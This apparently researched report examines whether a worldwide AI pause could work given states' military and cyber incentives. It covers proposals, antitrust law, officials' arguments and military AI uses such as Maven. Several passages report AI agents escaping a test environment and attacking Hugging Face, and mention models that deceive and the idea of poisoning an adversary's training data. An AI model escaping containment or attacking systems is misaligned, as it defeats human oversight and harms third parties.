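# Whether AI development could be paused worldwide, given states' military and cyber reasons to continue

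## What a worldwide pause would mean and who has proposed one

A worldwide pause on AI development would be a temporary halt to training AI models more capable than existing ones. It would bind companies and governments, including armed forces and intelligence services, in every country able to build such models. Nobody has put one into force. The idea has had public advocates since 2023, and it became a political issue in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said that development was going too fast and should slow. The United States and China both rejected the idea. A common explanation is that states want advanced AI for their armed forces and for hacking rivals, fear that others will get it first, and so would continue even if every company stopped.

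### How developers make a frontier model, and who can

The models at issue are general-purpose systems that write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier AI. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The developer starts with more or less random weights, has the model guess the next fragment of an enormous body of text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks such as repairing a faulty program, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training requires compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. A frontier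 training run uses a great deal of compute for weeks or months.

It also takes skilled people, though AI now does much of what they used to do. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, a leading American developer, divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code in the company's codebase.

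Once training ends, a model's weights are a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model on far less hardware than training needed. Most of the leading American developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. A halt to training can prevent new models, but it cannot recall the copies people already have.

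Few organisations can develop AI at the frontier. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate this work, citing revenues and benchmark scores. Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Alberto thought China was far enough behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead. That is one commentator's opinion, and whether it is correct matters a good deal, because the shorter a country's lead, the sooner a delay could erase it.

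Private firms train frontier AI, and governments are mostly their customers. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to help with offensive cyber operations. Washington can also restrict who else gets the technology. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

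### Pausing, pacing and banning

A pause is temporary, so its terms have to include the conditions for ending it. Under a ban, states would give up more capable AI permanently. Pacing is milder than either, because developers keep training better models but do so more slowly, for instance by waiting for safety tests to catch up before each step. News coverage has tended to treat pausing and pacing as the same thing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), for example, described growing support for one or the other in a single phrase. The difference matters to a defence ministry, which would still get stronger models every year under pacing, though later than it otherwise would, but would get none during a pause. A government that accepts pacing may therefore still refuse a pause, and one that refuses even pacing is unlikely to agree to a pause.

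Pauses also differ in who has to stop. In a company pause, AI companies stop voluntarily and governments have no obligations. In a national pause, one government orders a halt within its territory, which may or may not include its own agencies. Only a worldwide pause covers every state able to build frontier AI, and the explanation of why states would refuse concerns this kind of pause.

Stopping development is also different from stopping use. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The stronger models would still exist inside the companies, and a government customer could ask for them. A pause on training, by contrast, would let armed forces and intelligence services keep using every model they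 already have. Existing models would still give them substantial capabilities. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, and reports that one of its models found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of work on important systems.

People use the word "feasible" in at least three senses. It can mean that the governments that matter would agree to a pause, that each could verify the others' compliance, or that the arrangement would last as long as it needed to. An agreement can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Anthropic gives as an example of successful verification, had the consent of both superpowers and a working inspection system, but it still collapsed in 2019. The conditions also depend on one another, since a state that doubts it could catch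 cheating has less reason to sign.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers, including Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly, but the laboratories kept training.

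Three years later, a more conditional request came from inside the industry. In their June 2026 report for the Anthropic Institute, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark worried about recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without people. They did not think it had arrived, but they thought the trend pointed toward it, because the length of task that models could reliably finish was doubling about every four months, where it had earlier taken seven. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. For a pause to be useful, they wrote, several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The terms would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what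 lifts it and who adjudicates.

Anthropic describes a verifiable pause as difficult because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have ordinary civilian uses, and anyone who secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. Even detecting a forbidden run, a lower standard than verifying that none is under way, is harder than the equivalent task for other technologies. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but the main effect would be to change which company leads. Anthropic added that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That commitment requires little of Anthropic until such verification is possible. The listed conditions also concern laboratories, so a pause could meet them while a state kept training its own model, although any verification system able to expose secret work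 would presumably have to cover state programmes too.

OpenAI briefly paused some of its work after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed its wider development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the model was on the market as GPT-6 Astra by early September. The pause lasted at most two months and did not bind OpenAI's competitors.

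On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but they did not ask for a pause. They went to the government because competition pressures each company not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers the day after publication and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. Within days the programmer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

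Anthropic's chief executive took up the statement's title in September. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that since about that summer AI had been speeding up its own development, and that the Hugging Face attack would have been catastrophic had the agents been more capable and no better behaved. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

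- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside inspectors the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Holland & Knight give the example of a checkpoint: a model that can break into software on its own at a certain success rate must pass specified safety tests before development continues.
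- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said explicitly that none of this meant halting training. He had seen little sense in the 2023 proposal because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, and could not deceive or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he compared studying them for those dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

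This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the 2023 signers also wanted to use the six months to draw up shared safety rules and build institutions to oversee AI. Neither task required a dangerous model to study. The lost time looks serious given the warning in Anthropic's own June report that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and that AI will not allow that long.

Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the essay on the day it appeared. At the end of September, several companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). None of this brought the industry closer to a pause. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*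 (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The last two reasons concern whether a pause would be desirable. Only the first concerns whether it is feasible, and it assumes that authoritarian states would not stop.

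AI companies have proposed managing the pace of development or creating the means to pause it later. Most of those who want a binding halt that applies to states are outside the industry, and some have drafted treaties to establish one.

### Antitrust law and a halt by companies alone

Even a pause agreed among companies faces a legal obstacle in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could class an agreement on the pace of AI development as a restriction on output, and that a safety motive would then probably not make it legal. The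 firm cites a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap work endangers the public, and the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Companies face less legal risk if they fund safety research together and each decide separately how fast to develop AI, but that would not be a joint slowdown.

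The first lawsuit came on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver; Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present the request as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and the refusal to wait as proof of intent. *Lawsuit says Anthropic,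 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the July staff statement but do not object to a company slowing down on its own. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case.

Companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have shown little enthusiasm. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that regulation plus an exemption would protect the incumbents from new rivals. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any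 laboratory with a specific concern. Most of the outside experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. Guidance would help companies share reports of incidents and software flaws, as a 2014 policy statement already does for cyber threats. It would help less with a joint slowdown, because it governs only what the agencies choose to prosecute, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

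A company can lawfully pause alone, but that achieves little, and a joint pause, which might achieve more, exposes every participant to triple damages. A statute would remove this legal risk, since a company that obeys an order to stop has not conspired with anyone. The plaintiffs themselves stress that no agency had compelled the slowdown. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes in order to attack it. But a government would have to be willing to pass such a statute, and an American statute would not bind developers in China.

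## The argument that governments would continue without the companies

Suppose the antitrust problem went away and every AI company in the world agreed to stop. People tend to put the argument that governments would carry on anyway in a sentence or two, as if it were obvious, and that leaves steps out. With the steps put back in, the argument runs:

1. Newer models give armed forces and intelligence services large advantages.
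2. A government can obtain such models even if its companies stop making them.
3. Each major state would rather continue than risk falling behind.
4. No state could be sure in time that its rivals had stopped.

Its defenders conclude that a company pause would not stop AI development and that a worldwide pause is out of reach. These conclusions rest on different premises. The first depends on governments having a motive to continue (premise 1), having the means (premise 2) and deciding to go ahead (premise 3). Premise 4 adds little to it, because a company pause puts no duty on governments and so leaves them no promises to check. The second conclusion does not need premise 2, because a government that could never train a frontier model itself can still block a worldwide pause by refusing to order its companies to stop. Evidence that states depend on their companies would therefore weaken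 the first conclusion but barely affect the second.

States fear breakout, in which a rival resumes forbidden development, usually in secret, to gain a lead. In premise 4, "in time" means within the response window, the time a state has to act before the rival's gain becomes decisive, so a state does not have to catch a breakout immediately.

### Who has made the argument

American officials were making parts of this argument within days of the 2023 open letter. On March 30, General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, told a House subcommittee that the American military's advantage over China in AI was "tenuous". He warned that it would weaken if private AI leaders halted their work, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

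The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the transcript of an April 19 session of its cybersecurity subcommittee, discusses the argument at greater length. Senator Mike Rounds said the greater risk was pausing while "our near-peer competitors leap ahead". He then asked three witnesses whether anyone could expect other countries to consider a break. He also asked what would happen if the United States slowed down while the rest of the world went on, a question that assumes America would pause alone.

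Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, answered that a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible" to broker because it would be hard to verify and enforce (premise 4). He also doubted that democracies would know how to use the time a pause gave them. But he thought Washington's 2022 export controls on AI chips could at least delay China's access to powerful computing. Gizmodo reported that he and another witness also raised the possibility of "poisoning" an adversary's training data to buy time.

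Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", except that the adversary would have gained the advantage. He worried that Chinese rules, which require AI models to reflect socialist values, could become the world's standard. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the military technology company Shift5, called a pause unworkable. He said adversaries would continue, and the United States would fall behind in cybersecurity and military uses and lose its say over the ethics of both. Both arguments are versions of premise 3. Neither man discussed what China would do if the United States offered to stop at the same time.

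The witnesses had interests in the matter. Palantir and Shift5 sell to the military, and Sankar asked in the same appearance that at least 5% of the defence budget go to capabilities "that will terrify our adversaries". RAND runs research centres for the Pentagon. These interests are a reason to examine the witnesses' premises, but not to reject them.

Late in the session Matheny also said that the strongest argument *for* a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their security so that adversaries could not steal their models. He thought a dangerous AI-designed weapon would most likely come from a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology. If he was right, rivals' progress depends partly on American progress, and an American halt would slow them too, at least somewhat, though nobody at the hearing took this up.

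In 2023, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered "No" to those who advocated "taking a knee for six months" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote that year that hesitation over military AI "will be punished" (Fortune, 2023). Palantir repeated the argument in a manifesto published in April 2026, writing that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons (Fortune, 2026).

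Amodei gave the most complete statement of this argument by an AI executive in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argued that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, whether by agreement or by law, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement. His version is about authoritarian governments, but the general argument applies the same reasoning to the US government.

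Some critics of a pause have put more weight on relations between states. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, repeated its earlier argument that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would not trust one another enough to stop, or want to open their best software and hardware to foreign inspectors. The group added that nobody could force a powerful government to comply even if inspectors reliably caught violations, a point the four premises leave out. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, considered a conditional slowdown among the few actors able to build frontier models, a more plausible proposal than a freeze on all AI. He thought this would fail too, because Washington would not accept a freeze without being able to confirm Beijing's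 compliance, and Beijing would not stop while American firms were ahead.

Amodei's September essay on pacing brought a new round of refusals. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI official, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, called AI a race the United States cannot lose, according to the Hungarian news story *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* in Népszava. Chebaro, a newspaper columnist, stated the full claim in *Man versus machine in the age of AI*: "whatever the private sector does, governments will want to drive this capability".

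### Three claims of different strength

"Governments would continue" can mean several things, and people often use evidence for the weakest of them to support the strongest.

In its weakest form, the argument is that states would keep using and adapting the models they already have. This requires only a weaker form of premise 1, that existing models are useful to states, which hardly anyone doubts. Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier AI, whereas perhaps 80,000 in the whole department had used AI before. According to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, the National Security Agency kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software, despite wider Pentagon restrictions on the company's products. A pause on training would permit continued use of existing models, so such use is no objection to a pause. Adaptation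 is less clear, because an agency could give an existing model more reinforcement learning on hacking tasks and produce a model that is better at hacking than any before it. The terms of a pause would have to settle whether that counts as training a more capable model.

A stronger claim is that states would not let their companies stop. This needs premises 1 and 3, but not premise 2 as written, because a government needs only some hold over its companies, through money, contracts or legal orders, and does not have to replace them. Nakasone's warning that the American advantage would erode if private developers halted implies that Cyber Command had no substitute for them. Matheny told the Senate Armed Services Committee that commercial firms drive the technology and that the expertise to assess it is concentrated in the private sector. Sankar, another Senate witness, complained that the Pentagon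 could not run the leading language models on its secret networks. The department's access has clearly improved since 2023, but this testimony is still evidence that a government would want its companies to keep working. If anything, it is evidence against the idea that the government could manage without them.

The strongest claim is that governments would train new frontier models themselves. This requires premises 1, 2 and 3 at full strength. Premise 2 is the most demanding, because a state would have to assemble the chips, staff and know-how. The claim that a state would do this even after signing a worldwide pause also requires premise 4, or some other reason for the state to break its word. Much of the rhetoric sounds like this claim but falls short of it. Palantir wrote in its manifesto, in a passage quoted by DW, that "The question is not whether AI weapons will be built", but this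 does not specify what those weapons would run on, and many could run on existing models. Chebaro's sentence is about what governments will want, not what they could build.

The two stronger claims also describe different ways a company pause would fail. If states will not let their companies stop, the pause never begins. If states would build the models themselves, companies could pause, but AI development would move into government laboratories, where fewer outsiders could probably see it. If either claim is true of even one leading state, a worldwide pause cannot happen.

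### Stopping alone, stopping together and slowing down

Premise 3 compares continuing with being the one who stopped while a rival went on. It does not address whether a state would rather have everyone stop than have everyone race. A government can dread falling behind and still prefer that everyone stop, much as two rival shops may each open on Sundays only because the other does. States that would not stop alone may therefore still be willing to stop together.

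Officials and commentators often confuse a unilateral pause with a negotiated one. Stanley rejected unilateral disarmament, which the main proposals of 2026 did not ask for. After the laboratory employees' July letter, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill for a pause on the day Stanley spoke, had already called on Trump and Xi to negotiate one between them. MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* compares the situation to the campaign for nuclear disarmament, when nobody wanted to go first. That reluctance is a real obstacle, but only to going first. John Strand, a security company owner and one of the experts in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*,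 said more exactly that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

The argument needs premise 4 because, if a state cannot tell whether its rival has stopped, agreeing to stop together is about as risky as stopping alone. This makes Matheny's objection much better than Stanley's, and it means the case against a worldwide pause depends heavily on how well states could check on one another.

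The Internet Governance Project would answer that checking compliance is not enough without enforcement, but that seems too strong. A state that catches a rival cheating can resume its own training without forcing the rival to comply. The threat to do so may deter cheating, provided the state would have enough time to respond. It would not have enough time if a secret lead of a few months were decisive. A pause that both sides accept can also break down later. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes the opposing view that a pause may be feasible in principle, but the United States and China fear falling behind too much to sustain it.

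None of the four premises concerns speed, so they don't show that governments would continue at the same pace without the companies. A determined state programme that had lost the companies' revenue, and perhaps many of their staff, could still take years longer to reach the same point. That delay would provide most of what people who want time to make AI safe hoped to get from a pause. Amodei's January essay calls a halt untenable but allows for slowing down. He wanted to deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment, which would slow them by a few years, and let democracies use part of the resulting lead to build more carefully. By September he was proposing a speed limit on AI that improves itself, as the hardest kind of international agreement. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press story in The Times of Israel, quotes the reasoning behind this proposal, which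 is that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little.

That holds if both sides slow by about the same amount. If only the more careful side slows, its lead shrinks, and Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. So the point about speed is only a partial defense of a company pause, which would have to delay rivals as well.

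### Whether the belief makes itself true

Unlike premise 1, which is about what models can do, premise 3 is about what governments will choose, and their choices depend partly on what they think other governments will choose. If Washington is certain that Beijing will never stop, it has no reason to offer a pause or fund ways to verify one. Beijing then sees the American government racing ahead and concludes that restraint would be foolish, so both governments continue, as each expected the other to.

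Official writing shows signs of this. In January 2026 the US defence secretary signed a memorandum ordering the military to become an "AI-first" force. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, notes that the phrase "the AI arms race" appears on the memorandum's fifth page, in a passage about system architecture, with no argument that such a race exists. Procurement staff who receive the order have to act as though the race exists. Singh adds that nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning, so the figures on it come from people who profit from them.

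Judgements of what is feasible can also change quickly. In January Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he wanted the industry to slow down. His reasons did not make AI any less valuable to armies. He changed his mind only about slowing, not about stopping, but the change suggests that some of his confidence in January reflected how little anyone had tried to slow AI down.

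Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation decides which uses of a technology are profitable. This argument applies better to companies than to states, because a government can change the incentives of every firm on its territory, but no higher authority can change those of the United States and China.

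The objection is limited, too, because hopeful beliefs do not make a hidden training run easier to find, and a state that trusted a rival without being able to check might lose. The objection's strength depends on why premise 4 is true, if it is. Pessimism contributes to the problem insofar as states cannot verify a pause because nobody has built the tools, but it is an accurate description insofar as training is inherently easy to hide. Amir calls the determinism "partial". He thinks fear and competition have already ensured that the race will go on, and he would focus on restraints that benefit each state whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers China perhaps the greatest barrier to a pause but still favours attempting a collective effort against the odds.

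## What armed forces gain from newer AI models

The argument's first premise is that newer models give armed forces large advantages, but most of the evidence cited for it concerns AI of any age, including models that a pause would leave in use. Testing the premise requires knowing which military jobs use frontier models and which use specialised ones. Specialised models are much smaller, and each is trained for a single job, such as spotting vehicles in drone video. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, but notes that it is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions.

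### Intelligence analysis

The best public evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon to analyse intelligence and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 with drone video. Analysts at the time were spending sixteen-hour days watching footage for small anomalies, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record*. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day of images from one commercial company's satellites.

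Project Maven's specialised computer-vision models find objects in satellite and drone images, draw a box round each and suggest a label, which a person checks. Much of the rest of the gain comes from fairly ordinary software that puts many sources (179 in 2024) on one map. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

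Language models summarise reports, answer questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A former Maven technology chief said they also help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. How well they do this work depends on general reasoning, so newer models probably help more here than in any other military use outside cyber operations.

Mistakes in this work can also be hard to see. According to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came to light only after American forces had moved to compel an inspection of the ship, and one source thought the incident had nearly started a war. A better model might not have made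 the mistake, and more checking by people might also have caught it.

### Choosing targets

Maven also matches targets with weapons. The user selects a detected object, the software ranks the forces that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and the user orders the strike from the same screen. Staff used to need eight or nine separate systems to do this.

An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it a further five times faster. If that is right, frontier models have added a good deal, but less than specialised ones. The clearest public measurement comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This hundredfold saving in staff owed little or nothing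 to frontier models, because Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring the first one, Anthropic's Claude, to classified networks.

The war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Classified use of Maven rose 89% in a month. Use of its language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day, according to Pentagon figures in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. That is roughly what 80,000 heavy individual users would use. Staff clearly wanted the language models, but the Pentagon declined to give examples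 of what staff had produced with them.

Estimates of the speed-up vary, even within a single source. Stanley's testimony describes targeting times falling "from days into seconds" in one passage and "from weeks to hours" in another. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, whereas Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion. These two figures are easiest to reconcile if the tenfold increase refers to something narrower, such as what a given number of staff can process.

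American forces struck thirteen thousand targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Manson's book, as cited by Kane and Chaudhry, credits Maven with reaching 5,000 targets in a single day. So for most of the campaign Maven could probably supply targets much faster than American forces were striking them, and a faster model would have added little. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still striking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively closed. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again, even with AI.

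Iran is a much weaker opponent than China, though. A war over Taiwan would involve far more targets, many of them moving, so the speed of targeting could become the limiting factor, which it was not in Iran.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 died. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, so what outsiders know about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

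The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two, some time between 2013 and 2016. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The database continued to list the site as military.

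Bloomberg's sources, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, blamed several things: the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to check targets, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff, and some people at the regional command relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No reporting has established that an AI system picked the school by itself.

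CNN's sources, however, said that the targeting platform did contain alerts and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If CNN's sources are right, a more capable model would probably not have saved the school, because people were already ignoring warnings. Software that compared recent imagery with the database might have saved it if Bloomberg's sources are right, but Palantir has since built tools for re-reviewing the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that such a check did not require better models.

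### Drones and missile defence

The largest sum in the Pentagon's AI plans is for drones. At a May hearing covered by The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, had $225 million in fiscal year 2026, and that the Pentagon has asked Congress for about $55 billion for the group for 2027. That is more than 240 times as much. In the same budget, the Pentagon requests $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing battles.

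Hardly any of the $55 billion appears to depend on frontier training. The Pentagon wants to copy Ukraine's approach. According to Stanley, manufacturers there now make millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. A drone at that price cannot carry the computers a frontier model needs, and it cannot rely on a connection to a data centre because the enemy jams its radio link. Russia and Ukraine have both responded with drones that recognise a target and steer the last stretch without a pilot, which takes a small vision model on a cheap chip. This kind of recognition sometimes fails too, and a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that Minab had exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

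Coordinating a large swarm is harder, and more general models may help. The Pentagon is testing semi-autonomous swarms through Swarm Forge, one of its priority projects. For now, Stanley praises Ukraine for its low costs and its habit of fixing battlefield problems quickly.

Frontier models are even less suited to intercepting missiles. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told the same hearing that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, might use interceptors in space to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. Software would have to track the missile and guide the interceptor in that time, and a general model that reasons in words is too slow and unpredictable for this narrow task. Engineers may well use frontier models to design the interceptor, though it would not need one to operate.

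The Iran war also exposed weaknesses that no AI model would fix. American and allied forces intercepted most of Iran's opening attacks, but one drone reached a command post in Kuwait undetected and killed six soldiers. A surviving officer said the post had "no dedicated protection" against drones, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. Stanley objected to the cost of firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone.

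### Logistics and office work

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon learned from the war that it needed a better way to plan using a 90-day picture of its munitions, and that it has since extended Maven to supply, readiness and budgeting. Stanley's office and the American command in Europe have also built a shared registry of weapons, training and logistics for Ukraine. The hard part is getting incompatible databases to exchange records. Language models make the combined records easier to query, and existing models can already do that.

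GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier AI, had 1.2 million users in May. It was also running about 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out routine tasks by themselves. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five (Fortune, 2026). Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, so the savings could be large. But any big bureaucracy might save time this way, and a rival is unlikely to lose a war because it lacks these savings.

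### What China's armed forces are buying

China's military publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, have analysed thousands of them. According to The Decoder, the requests cover uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. Most of these are jobs for specialised models. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya quoted the researchers as concluding that China's military is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is counting on incremental gains.

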